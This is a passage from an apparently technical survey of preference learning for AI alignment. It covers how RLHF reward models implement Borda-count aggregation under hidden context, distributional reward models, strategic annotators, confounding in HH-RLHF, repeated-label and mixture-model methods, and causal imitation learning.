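The left side is the number of wins that the fitted scores predict for $a$ if it meets every other answer once, and the right side is the number it actually gets on average. We can add a half to both sides, as if $a$ had also tied with itself, so that every answer faces the same opponents. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against each opponent, so its predicted total is also higher. Because predicted and actual totals are equal, ranking answers by score is the same as ranking them by actual total. Voting theorists call this total the Borda count.

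The mathematics is much older than RLHF. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the equation to Zermelo in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, and note that Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it. Those early writers assumed that the data followed the Bradley-Terry model, in which case the Borda order is also the order of the true scores. With hidden context, the two orders can differ.

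Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table compares the actual preferences with those that the best-fitting scores imply.

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first | Share implied by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

A's Borda count is $0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2$ and B's is $0.4 + 1 = 1.4$, so the reward model ranks B first. A wins a majority against both B and C, but B gains more from its unanimous win over C. If C is removed, A beats B by 0.6 to 0.4 and comes first, although no annotator's preferences have changed. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the same example with five people choosing a colour. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that voting theorists have long known that the Borda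 rule can fail to choose an option that wins every head-to-head contest.

The theorem also holds when some answers are sampled more often than others. Halpern and colleagues show that answers are then ranked by their average chance of winning against an opponent drawn the way the developer draws them. In the example, if A and B are equally common, B ranks first when C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers, and A ranks first when C makes up less. So the inferred preference between A and B depends partly on how often a language model produces C. Paraphrases make this worse, because a model may generate one answer in many slightly different wordings. Halpern and colleagues describe work by Procaccia and colleagues that reduces the effect by giving less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but this requires choosing how to measure similarity.

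The same problem arises without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, with enough data, the answers whose probability rises most relative to the starting model are those with the highest Borda counts. Some developers instead collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, the reward model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win (the Copeland rule). This rule would put A first here.

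Real reward models can't set each answer's score independently, because the same parameters determine all the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model with this restriction can rank an answer below one that every annotator thinks is worse. The Borda theorem is therefore best read as describing the target of the training objective.

### Whether the Borda winner is the wrong answer

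It is tempting to conclude that B's victory is a mistake, but that depends on how strongly people feel. Here are two sets of values that produce exactly the same rankings:

| | Value of A, B, C to the 60% | Value of A, B, C to the 40% | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 10, 9, 0 | 0, 10, 5 | 6.0 | 9.4 |
| Second case | 10, 1, 0 | 9, 10, 9.5 | 9.6 | 4.6 |

In the first case B is a good compromise, but in the second it makes the majority much worse off and barely helps the minority. The comparisons are identical, so no method that uses only comparisons can get both cases right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general with an even simpler example. Half of the annotators prefer one answer and half prefer the other, and the data look the same whichever half feels three times as strongly.

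A reward model can also recommend a worse answer when the majority and the average agree. In another of their examples, 60% of people value answer A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value B at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values C at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair most people prefer the answer with the higher average. B still has the highest Borda count, so a reward model would recommend B, even though its average value is less than half of A's.

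In simpler kinds of disagreement, the hidden context adds random variation to each answer's value, independently and with the same distribution for every answer. The reward model then still generally ranks answers by their average value. This condition is close to the assumption behind the softmax rule, and it fails in cases like the clinic.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count converts the value each person places on an answer into a percentile rank among all the answers, then averages those ranks. Very strong feelings therefore count for less than in an ordinary average of the values. That is bad for the student who needs a Pell Grant, but it also limits the influence of a small group with extreme views.

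### The incentive to misreport

Annotators who understand the Borda rule can sometimes get a better result by lying. In the three-answer example, A's supporters could report their preference for A truthfully but pretend to prefer C to B. If they all did, B's count would fall from 1.4 to 0.8 and C's would rise from 0.4 to 1.0, so A would win with 1.2. A would also win if just over a third of them did this.

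Keeping each annotator's labels separate does not solve this. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) found that two methods designed for people with different preferences are not strategyproof, meaning that an annotator can sometimes do better by being dishonest. One of these methods maximises the annotators' average reward, and they show that a single dishonest annotator can make its result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, this person disagrees strongly with everyone else and gains influence by pretending to care about a feature of the answers that nobody actually cares about.

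They also prove that with $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method, meaning one that gives no annotator a reason to lie, achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average reward in the worst case. The proof relies on a classic theorem about elections, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. Their proposed method takes the median of the annotators' estimated preferences and, under extra assumptions about the data and the available policies, leaves only a small incentive to lie.

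The Borda theorem and the work on strategic annotators give worst-case results and don't measure how often people lie. Paid annotators who see a random selection of pairs have little reason to lie, since they rarely care which answer wins and don't know how others voted. An organised group of users rating a chatbot's answers about the group's cause would have more reason to lie and a better chance of coordinating.

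### Detecting hidden context without recovering it

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version the reward model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for every answer, and the probability that people prefer $a$ to $b$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right),$$

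where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Training makes the recorded labels as probable as possible. A large $s$ pulls the predictions towards 50%, so an answer gets one when people disagree about it more than its average score would suggest. A second version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores, which lets it represent an answer that some people love and others hate.

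An overall measure of disagreement comes from comparing the two sources of variation:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of } \mu \text{ across answers}}{\text{variance of } \mu \text{ across answers} + \text{average } s^2}.$$

If the recorded text accounted for everything, $r^2$ would be 1. More labels from the same process would not raise it to 1, because the spread represents disagreement that remains however much data the learner has.

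In a simulated test, each answer had a number between 0 and 1, and its value equalled that number up to 0.8. Above 0.8, a hidden coin toss either doubled the value or reduced it to zero, so the average value kept rising. An ordinary reward model's scores fell sharply after 0.8, as the Borda count predicts. The new method gave each answer above 0.8 a wide spread of possible scores, correctly identifying where the coin toss affected the value.

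The researchers then used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which half of the labels mark the more helpful answer and half mark the less harmful one. They trained reward models on these labels without including which objective applied to each. To test the models, they used 187 prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, each with one safe answer and one harmful answer. The last two rows of the table use the version with ten possible scores. The cautious score is the first percentile of an answer's range of scores.

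| Reward model | Trained on | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from penalising answers with a wide spread. Modelling the spread did not help by itself, and using the average score gave worse results than the standard model. The version with a mean and a standard deviation showed the same pattern, at 30.5% with the average score and 20.3% with the cautious one.

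Caution worked here because the answers people disagreed about were often the harmful ones. The same rule could penalize an answer about Pell Grants, since students disagree about those too. The spread shows where labels conflict, but not whether the cause is a second objective, a fact that some annotators knew, or a group with different needs. Hadfield-Menell, in the talk *Preference Learning in Alignment*, describes detection as the method's main use. A wide spread is a reason to examine the data and try to record more of the context.

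Even detection is limited, because $r^2$ is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the version with a mean and standard deviation, $r^2$ was 0.89 for helpfulness, 0.77 for harmlessness, and 0.53 for the two combined. In the other version, the values were 0.63, 0.53, and 0.41. A score of 0.53 therefore came from mixed objectives in one version and a single objective in the other. A developer who has only the mixed dataset would have no baseline, much as an analyst can't interpret a single perturbation size from minimum-perturbation IRL.

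The method also treats the scores of the two answers in a comparison as independent, although the same annotator judges both in the same context. If each answer wins half the time, equal mean scores fit the data perfectly, whatever the spread. Halpern and colleagues point out more generally that one comparison per person is not enough to distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Comparisons of other pairs may help, but linking several labels to the same annotator is more direct.

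### When the hidden factor also shapes the prompts

Siththaranjan and colleagues had to alter HH-RLHF to run this experiment because, with the original labels, the prompts revealed which objective applied. The helpfulness prompts were mostly harmless questions and requests, whereas most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), this is because Anthropic collected the two sets separately and, for the harmlessness set, asked crowd workers to try to elicit harmful responses and choose the more harmful one. To hide the objective, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 used the same objective as the original annotators, its labels matched theirs 63% of the time.

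It may seem convenient that a prompt reveals the annotator's objective, because the reward model can then apply the right one. But it makes the objective a hidden confounder, which affects both the prompts people write and the answers they prefer. The Borda theorem assumed that the mix of contexts is the same for every comparison. If it varies with the prompt $x$, the labels show

$$\sum_z P(z|x)\,p_z(y_1 \succ y_2|x),$$

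where $p_z$ is the preference of people in context $z$. To predict what users in general would prefer if they all sent that prompt, the learner needs the same sum with $P(z)$ in place of $P(z|x)$.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, use medical experts as one example. To illustrate the possible error with invented numbers, suppose doctors are 10% of a chatbot's users but write 80% of its questions about drug interactions. They prefer a technical answer 90% of the time, and other users prefer it 20% of the time. Then 76% of the labels on this subject favor technical answers, so the reward model scores them about 1.15 higher than the alternative. If all users were equally likely to ask, only 27% of the labels would favor technical answers, which should score about 1.0 lower.

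The 76% figure is right for the people who currently ask these questions, but it becomes wrong when the mix of users changes, for example because a pharmacy adds the chatbot to its website. The clinic's inferred reward failed in the same way when the learner applied it to a clinic with sicker patients. More data from the original users would only make the learner more confident in the 76%.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out the assumptions a learner needs to predict preferences for new combinations of people and prompts. The recorded label must be the one the annotator would give to that prompt and those answers, so the previous task, for example, must not affect it. Which prompts and answers a person judges must be unrelated to how that person would judge them, at least after allowing for recorded facts about the person. Economists and statisticians call this unconfoundedness, and its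 role is similar to that of "missing at random" in data with gaps. Each relevant combination must also have some chance of appearing in the data, a condition called positivity.

Positivity can't hold for exact texts, because few prompts recur word for word. One alternative is to assume that preferences depend on a smaller set of underlying features, such as how technical or how safe an answer is, and to require that the data cover the combinations of those features. A reward model can then judge a new text by its features. But if doctors write all the questions about drug interactions, the data contain no patient's judgement of them, and the condition fails however the learner describes the text.

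Their experiment with HH-RLHF varies $\rho$, the probability that the type of prompt matches the annotator's objective. At $\rho = 1$, as in the original dataset, people seeking helpfulness write only ordinary prompts and people concerned with harm write only provocative ones. At $\rho = 0.5$, the type of prompt is random, so there is no confounding. At $\rho = 0.9$, one comparison in ten would break the pattern in the original dataset.

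They compared three reward models. The base model receives the annotator's objective along with the prompt and the answer. The multihead model processes the text in shared layers and has a separate output for each objective. The adversarial model adds a penalty when the shared layers encode which objective the annotator had, so that the outputs rely less on the link between objective and prompt. They tested each model on new prompts with labels for both the usual objective and the other one.

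When the objective and the type of prompt are perfectly correlated, the positivity condition fails, and a model cannot learn to judge the mismatched cases from more data of the same kind. The part of the multihead model that scores helpfulness is never trained on provocative prompts. The base model cannot separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the prompt, because the two always vary together in its training data. The adversarial penalty can help a model learn from a few exceptions to the pattern, but this data contains no exceptions.

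The researchers gave all three models each annotator's objective, which most real models lack. They could do this because HH-RLHF stores the two kinds of label separately. The learner therefore fails under a total link even when the confounder is fully visible. Any success at weaker links would be harder to reproduce with real data, because a dataset of ordinary users' feedback does not record objectives, and a user may not have a clear one to report.

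The remedy is to collect different data. A developer who pays annotators can assign prompts at random and ask for both kinds of label on both kinds of prompt, at little extra cost. Feedback from users is harder to fix because they choose what to ask. Showing a doctor's question to randomly chosen judges would remove the confounding, but they wouldn't know what the doctor needed the answer for, so their labels would lack the private information that made the doctor's judgement useful. Asking users for a written reason might preserve some of that information.

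### Changes in the annotator's state

An annotator's state can also be hidden context. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who label distressing material for long periods may start to prefer answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation and delay practical advice. The same person would then judge differently at different times, unlike with a stable difference between annotators.

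If a fraction $f$ of the labels come from people in an altered state, and that state raises the probability of preferring a certain kind of answer by $\delta$, the overall probability rises by $f\delta$. With a fifth of labels affected and an increase of 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. The reward model then scores that kind of answer higher than it should by $\ln(0.53/0.47)$, or about 0.12. During reinforcement learning, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of such an answer by $\exp(0.12/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the odds more than triple. The same step magnifies every other difference in reward, including the intended ones, so a small bias can matter but would not necessarily dominate.

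Annotators who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of upsetting prompts may also change together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain that this correlation does not alter the size of the bias but makes it harder to measure. In their example, 1,000 people work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, and provide only as much information as 48 independent people. The standard error of an even split rises from 1.6 to 7.2 percentage points, which is enough to conceal a change of 3 points.

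They have no direct evidence that this happens in RLHF. They infer it from reports of psychological strain among content moderators and safety labellers, who often work for the same kinds of contractor, and from psychological research showing that mood affects judgement. This makes the hypothesis plausible, but none of their values for $f$, $\delta$ or the correlation comes from measurements of people comparing chatbot answers.

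The proposed audit examines the behaviour of finished models more than the labels. It sends each model 200 prompts, divided equally between trauma, loneliness, neutral requests and borderline safety cases, and collects at least five answers to each. Software then measures features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings and how much validation it offers for each practical suggestion. If the hypothesis is right, the pattern will be strong for distressed users and weak for neutral requests, whereas training for general warmth would make all the answers warmer.

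A model could show that pattern because its developer wanted it to comfort distressed users. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge this, and say that the audit can detect the style but cannot attribute it to the annotators' state. They have planned, but not run, a pilot that would compare three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open model. GPT-4o rated the newly generated comparisons used to train Tulu, so the pilot would not test how human annotators' working conditions affect a model. It could still show whether the measurements are reliable, which is its stated purpose.

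Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's most direct prediction is that annotators prefer validating answers more as their exposure to distressing content grows. Testing this requires annotator identities, times and work histories, which companies rarely publish. Even with those records, a gradual change in the labels could reflect a change in the prompts or the instructions. A developer could avoid this problem by randomising the order of the comparisons, so that the same pairs appear early in some people's shifts and late in others'. If the labels then differed, time at work would be the cause, although the developer would still have to decide which labels better represent what users need. With about 2,200 independent labels from each half of the shift, the standard error of the difference would be 1.5 percentage points, small enough to detect most changes of the size they assume.

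## What repeated choices by the same person reveal

Suppose the annotators in one population choose between answers A and B at random, while in another, half always choose A and half always choose B. If each person labels the pair once, A gets half the labels in both populations, so a learner can't tell the populations apart even with a million labels. If each person labels it twice, the two labels agree half the time in the random population and every time in the divided one.

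A developer can ignore disagreement in the random population but has to decide whom to please in the divided one. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes a third population with the same even split, in which everyone thinks the two answers are equally good but the form makes them pick one. The paper proves that anonymous choices between two answers reveal only the overall balance of preference. A "no preference" button would show how many people have none, and asking the same people again would show how much of the disagreement is lasting.

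Write a label as $Y = 1$ for A and $Y = -1$ for B, and let $m$ be a person's average label over many repetitions. If a person's two labels $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent apart from that person's lasting tendency, the average of $YY'$ for that person is $m^2$. Over the whole population,

$$\text{Cov}(Y,Y') = E[m^2] - (E[m])^2 = \text{Var}(m),$$

which measures lasting disagreement. It is also twice the gap between how often two different people disagree and how often one person gives two different answers. If those figures are 50% and 20%, the variance is 0.6. With two equal and opposite groups, each person would then choose their favourite 89% of the time.

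The independence assumption is easy to violate. If people in the random population remembered and repeated their first answer 30% of the time, their two labels would disagree only 35% of the time, and the formula would give a lasting disagreement of 0.3 when the true value is 0. A person's mood may also affect both labels if they give them in the same shift. Collecting the two labels weeks apart would reduce both problems. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data that satisfied their assumptions.

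### Sorting people into types

A mixture model treats a population as a combination of several types. If type $z$ makes up a share $w_z$ of the population and chooses according to $\pi_z$, the probability of one person's sequence of choices is

$$P(a_1,\ldots,a_T|s_1,\ldots,s_T) = \sum_z w_z \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_z(a_t|s_t).$$

The same hidden type governs all of a person's choices, which is why linking them adds information. Two labels per person show how much people differ, but they may not show what the types are, as these two populations illustrate:

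| Types | Chance of choosing A | Single labels for A | Two labels agree | Three labels all A | Three labels all B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal groups | 70% and 30% | 50% | 58% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| A fifth and four fifths | 90% and 40% | 50% | 58% | 19.7% | 17.3% |

A model with two groups has three unknowns here: the size of one group and each group's chance of choosing A. Three labels per person are just enough to determine them. But the difference is small and would take about 2,600 annotators to reach two standard errors.

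Researchers usually fit these models by expectation-maximisation (EM), which robotics researchers also use to fill in hidden parts of a path. Here the missing fact is each person's type. Suppose the learner first guesses that there are two groups of equal size, one choosing A 70% of the time and the other 30%. By Bayes' rule, someone who chose A three times has a 93% chance of belonging to the 70% group, and someone who chose A twice and B once has a 70% chance. The learner counts these people as 0.93 and 0.70 of a member of that group, uses these weights to recalculate each group's size and choice rate, and then repeats both steps.

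Each round fits the data at least as well as the one before, but the process can be slow or stop at a poor answer. In the population in the table's second row, the A-preferring group makes up 20% of people, but the first round only moves the estimate from 50% to 49.6%. If the learner starts with two identical types, the types stay identical because every person is equally likely to belong to either. Researchers therefore try several starting points.

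### Hidden traits in sequences of decisions

The standard example of dynamic discrete choice is John Rust's 1987 model of bus maintenance. A manager repeatedly decides whether to replace an engine, weighing the cost of a new one against the rising cost of running the old one. The textbook chapter *Dynamic Discrete Choice* describes two ways to estimate such a model. In Rust's method, the learner guesses the costs, solves the manager's whole planning problem, compares the predicted choices with the real ones, and repeats with a new guess. The other method avoids most of this work by estimating the value of a situation from how often people make each choice in it.

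With a temperature of 1, the softmax rule gives

$$V(s) = Q(s,a) - \ln \pi(a|s),$$

apart from a constant. Replacing an engine has the same $Q$ at any mileage, since the new engine always starts at zero. If the manager replaces 1% of engines at low mileage and 10% at high mileage, having a low-mileage engine is worth $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, more.

This calculation can go wrong if the manager knows something lasting about an engine that the record omits. Suppose half the engines are fragile. Each month the manager replaces 20% of the fragile engines and 5% of the sturdy ones, and both rates double at high mileage, which engines reach after eight months. By then, only 17% of the fragile engines are still in use, compared with 66% of the sturdy ones, so fragile engines make up a fifth of those left. The overall replacement rate therefore rises only from 12.5% in the first month to 16% at high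 mileage. A learner that ignores fragility would greatly underestimate the effect of mileage on the manager's decisions, because high mileage doubles the replacement rate for every engine.

Arcidiacono and Miller (2011), in *Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, handle such traits by combining EM with the choice-frequency method. In the bus example, the learner would use each engine's history to estimate the chance that it is fragile, use these chances as weights to calculate separate replacement rates for fragile and sturdy engines, and update the estimated costs. The trait can be permanent or follow a Markov chain, in which its next value depends only on its current one. In their simulations, the method gave precise estimates with little computation.

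An algorithm can produce estimates even when the data do not determine the answer. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, show when the data do determine it. In a simple case, where the recorded situation changes in the same way for every type, three periods are enough, but the recorded variables must take at least as many values as there are types, and changes in them must affect the types' choices differently enough. With two types of engine, for instance, the learner would need at least two mileage bands.

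The problem is harder when one choice directly affects the next. Suppose a doctor's consecutive prescriptions for similar patients agree 68% of the time. Half the doctors might choose drug A 80% of the time and the other half 20%, or all doctors might repeat their last prescription 68% of the time out of habit. A third prescription distinguishes these explanations. If the doctors have lasting preferences, the first and third prescriptions also agree 68% of the time, but if they only have a habit, the figure falls to 56%.

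If doctors have both lasting preferences and habits, the learner needs more data. Kasahara and Shimotsu say six periods are enough when each choice depends only on the previous one and the pattern is stable over time. Economists, including Arcidiacono and Miller, often cited this result as proof that their models were identified. Higgins and Jochmans (2023), in *Identification of Mixtures of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, found a gap in the argument. Kasahara and Shimotsu separately analyse what follows each choice, but don't match the types of doctor across these analyses. A learner might find that, after prescribing A, one type prescribes it again 90% of the time and the other 40%, while after prescribing B, one type switches to A 60% of the time and the other 10%. The separate analyses don't show whether the doctors who repeat A 90% of the time switch to it 60% of the time, in which case they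 like A, or only 10% of the time, in which case they are acting out of habit.

Higgins and Jochmans close the gap and need only four observations per person, under three conditions:

- For each choice, a table of what people did just before it against what they did just after it must have as many independent rows as there are types.
- For each choice, the types must differ in how likely they are to follow some route away from it and back, or to repeat it immediately.
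- At least one choice must be connected to every other by a sequence that all types sometimes follow.

With two options, the method can distinguish at most two types from four observations and at most four types from six. In 10,000 simulated datasets, each with four choices by 500 people, the average estimate of one type's share was 41.4%, against a true value of 40%. The estimates had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, so a single dataset of this size gives only a rough idea of how common each type is.

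### What a second label adds to a reward model

A developer may want to rank answers by their average reward across all types of user. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that no method can learn this ranking from anonymous comparisons if there are at least two answers and two types of user, and the chance of preferring an answer varies continuously with its reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved a version of this result for people who always choose the answer they value more.

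For example, 80% of people might value an answer 2 points more than the alternative, while 20% value it 10 points less. Under the Bradley-Terry model, about 70% of labels would favour the answer, even though its average reward is 0.4 points lower. The same share of labels would favour it if everyone valued it 0.87 points more.

A second label from the same annotator makes an approximate correction possible. Let $\Delta$ be one person's difference in reward between two answers, $\bar\Delta$ its average over people, and $\sigma$ the Bradley-Terry curve (not the temperature). Standard training in effect treats the share of labels for the first answer as $\sigma(\bar\Delta)$. Adding the next useful term of a Taylor expansion gives

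$$E[\sigma(\Delta)] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\text{Var}(\Delta).$$

The paper also proves that the standard kinds of estimator cannot consistently recover this variance from anonymous data. With paired labels, the learner can use the same covariance as before to find the variance of people's choice probabilities. Dividing that by the squared slope of the curve, $\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2$, gives the approximate variance of $\Delta$.

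Suppose half the annotators value an answer 2 more than the alternative and half are indifferent, so the true average difference is 1. The annotators choose that answer about 69% of the time, and fitting a standard reward model to their labels gives a difference of 0.80. Starting from 0.80 and alternating between the two formulas gives about 1.01. The approximation is good here because the annotators do not differ much, but it can be poor when a few people feel very strongly.

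Annotators do not have to judge the same pair twice, because the researchers train a model on two different comparisons by each person and use it to predict how someone would judge one pair if asked twice. This avoids the memory problem but depends on the model generalising correctly. They tested the correction in a simulation with 40 possible prompts, 40 possible responses and three equally common types of user. Standard DPO favoured compromise responses, in line with the Borda ranking, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward. Making the correction stronger than the theory recommends brought the results even closer to the ideal policy.

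If one person of every type labels every pair, an exact method is available. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that everyone prefers the first answer, as opposed to everyone preferring the second, are

$$\prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = \exp\left(\sum_u \Delta_u\right).$$

The learner can therefore keep only the unanimous cases, take the logarithm of these odds and divide by the number of types to get the average difference. In the example with differences of 2 and 0, the odds are $e^2$, so the result is exactly 1.

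The researchers tried this on Meta's language model Llama-3-8B, with three simulated types of user who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Reward models trained on anonymous labels agreed with the true average reward in 89.6% of test cases, and those trained on unanimous labels in 93.9%. For DPO the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. These gains required labels from every type, so they don't show how well two labels per annotator would work on a language model.

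Requiring unanimity also wastes data. Ten indifferent people would all agree only about once in 500 attempts. The paper proves that with more than three types, any training loss that finds the ideal policy directly must discard every case of disagreement, provided the loss depends on the prompts and answers only through the policy being trained and the starting model. A developer can avoid this waste by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores, but must then train and store all of them.

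These methods also infer how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose. If someone chooses one answer over another 95% of the time, the estimated values of the two answers differ by about 2.9, even if the person cares little about the choice.

### Choosing among three answers

Developers could also ask each person to choose among three answers instead of two. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that one such choice per person can reveal a range of tastes that one choice between two answers cannot.

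Users in a hypothetical group can choose a blunt answer, a gentle one or one in between. Half of them value the blunt answer 2 units more than the middle one and the middle one 2 units more than the gentle one, and the other half have the opposite preferences. Every two-way comparison splits evenly, as it would if everyone were indifferent. When users choose among all three, the softmax rule predicts that 44% choose the blunt answer, 44% the gentle one and 12% the middle one. The middle answer would get a third of the choices if users were indifferent, as would each of the others, and about 24% if their preferences were half as strong.

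The general theorem, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from Fox and colleagues (2012), assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answers and that people choose by the softmax rule. The distribution of weights can then be recovered exactly from unlimited data if four conditions hold. There must be at least three options. Their features must vary freely in every direction around zero. People's weights must be unrelated to the options they see, which fails if doctors write most of the questions about drug interactions. The distribution must not have too many extreme values, which is true of most common distributions.

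This doesn't contradict the impossibility result for average reward, which concerns comparisons between two answers. But the theorem relies heavily on the softmax rule. If moods made everyone want bluntness one day and gentleness the next, few people would choose the middle answer, even though nobody had a lasting preference. So a single three-way choice can show that tastes vary, but we need repeated choices by the same person to learn whether those tastes last.

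Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea with simulated users choosing phrases that matched their personalities. Two of the three personality types were exact opposites, and each user made only one choice. The learner used expectation-maximization (EM) to train a separate language model for each type it inferred. The table shows how accurately the most suitable of these models predicted each type's preferences.

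| Training | First type (30% of users) | Its opposite (30%) | Third type (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM with two-way choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM with three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True types known, and more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices improved accuracy for the two opposing types, whose two-way choices largely cancel out, but slightly reduced it for the third type. Some of the improvement may come from the extra information in a choice among three options. Accuracy is still far lower than for known types.

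Many two-way choices by the same person can also reveal their weights, but the comparisons must vary in as many independent ways as there are features, which could mean thousands for a realistic reward model. In a second experiment, each simulated user answered 32 questions according to opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico or Pakistan. Compared with a single model, EM raised accuracy from 68.1% to 71.0% for Britain and from 75.4% to 76.7% for Pakistan, but lowered it by 1.7 points for Indonesia and 0.7 for Mexico. Even training on the users' true countries changed accuracy by less than 3 points in each case, so the types could add little.

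### Facts that matter only once

Repeated choices by the same doctor can help distinguish two explanations for the clinic's prescriptions. If three quarters of the doctors always prefer B and the rest always prefer A, any two prescriptions by the same doctor match. If all the doctors share a goal and respond to each patient's unrecorded blood pressure, two prescriptions for different patients match 62.5% of the time, whether or not the same doctor wrote both.

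But careless doctors who gave A to a random quarter of their patients would also match 62.5% of the time. In both cases the covariance between a doctor's prescriptions is zero, so a learner that looks for lasting traits treats the blood-pressure readings as noise. Following each doctor for years would not change this, because every new patient brings a new reading.

Repeated decisions about the same patient are more useful if the hidden fact lasts. Minimum-perturbation IRL uses this repetition when it fits one set of numbers to a whole hospital stay. Similarly, if blood pressure is missing from the charts, two doctors who independently measured the same patient's would choose the same treatment more often than two doctors treating different patients with identical charts. Their agreement would show that they were responding to something the chart omits, but not what it was or how much it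 mattered. If a relative's remark changes only one decision, there is no second choice to compare it with.

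## Copying a demonstrator who knows more

A learner may be able to copy what a demonstrator did even if it cannot work out what the demonstrator wanted. In the simplest method, behavioural cloning, the learner trains a model to predict the demonstrator's action from the recorded situation, then takes the predicted action. This method doesn't need a reward function, so it avoids the problem that many combinations of goals and information explain the same choices.

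Copying still fails at the original clinic. A learner that gives A to a random quarter of patients averages about 1.19, while the doctors average 3.25 and giving everyone A averages 2.5.

### When a copy does as well as the original

Missing information does not always harm a learner this much. Suppose the clinic stocks two identical brands of A, and doctors prescribe whichever one a sales representative mentioned last. The record omits the representative's visits, but a learner that picks between the brands at random in the same proportions does as well as the doctors, because the visits have no effect on recovery.

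*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) turns this distinction into a general test. The test uses a causal graph, which has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In the paper's example, a learner studies drone footage of a motorway to copy how drivers accelerate. The footage shows the cars' positions and speeds, $Z$, but not the tail light of the car in front, $L$. The driver uses both $Z$ and $L$ to choose an acceleration, $X$. The reward, $Y$, is how well the car is driven.

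To apply the test, we delete the arrows that leave $X$ and look at the paths that still connect $X$ to $Y$. If some set of the learner's inputs blocks all of these paths, a learner that copies $P(x|z)$ for those inputs earns the demonstrator's average reward. Here are two versions of the motorway graph:

| | Graph that fails | Graph that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tail light affect acceleration? | Yes | Yes |
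| Does it affect the reward in any other way? | Yes | No |
| Path through the tail light | $X \leftarrow L \rightarrow Y$, which $Z$ cannot block | None that $Z$ leaves open |

In the first graph, a lit tail light makes the driver brake and also makes braking the right choice. Zhang and colleagues give a numerical example in which drivers who see the light always score 1. The light is on half the time regardless of the recorded traffic, so an exact copy of their behavior that can't see the light chooses correctly half the time and scores 0.5. The clinic has the same structure, with blood pressure in place of the tail light.

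The condition is necessary and sufficient, given only the graph. If no set of inputs passes, no policy matches the demonstrator in every world that fits the graph, though one may still match in a particular world. Zhang and colleagues show that the learner can sometimes use the data to find such a policy. Suppose acceleration and the tail light affect the reward only through the gap between the cars, which the drone records. If the learner can calculate how each policy would change the gap, it can look for one that produces the same distribution of gaps as the drivers. That policy will earn the same average reward as theirs.

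Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim extended the test to sequences of decisions in 2021. The extended test checks each action assuming that the learner, not the demonstrator, will take all the later ones (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). An action passes if the learner's inputs block the paths as before, or if the action no longer affects the reward. For example, a doctor's reason for choosing the first dose doesn't matter if the learner will replace that dose before it takes effect.

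### When extra inputs do harm

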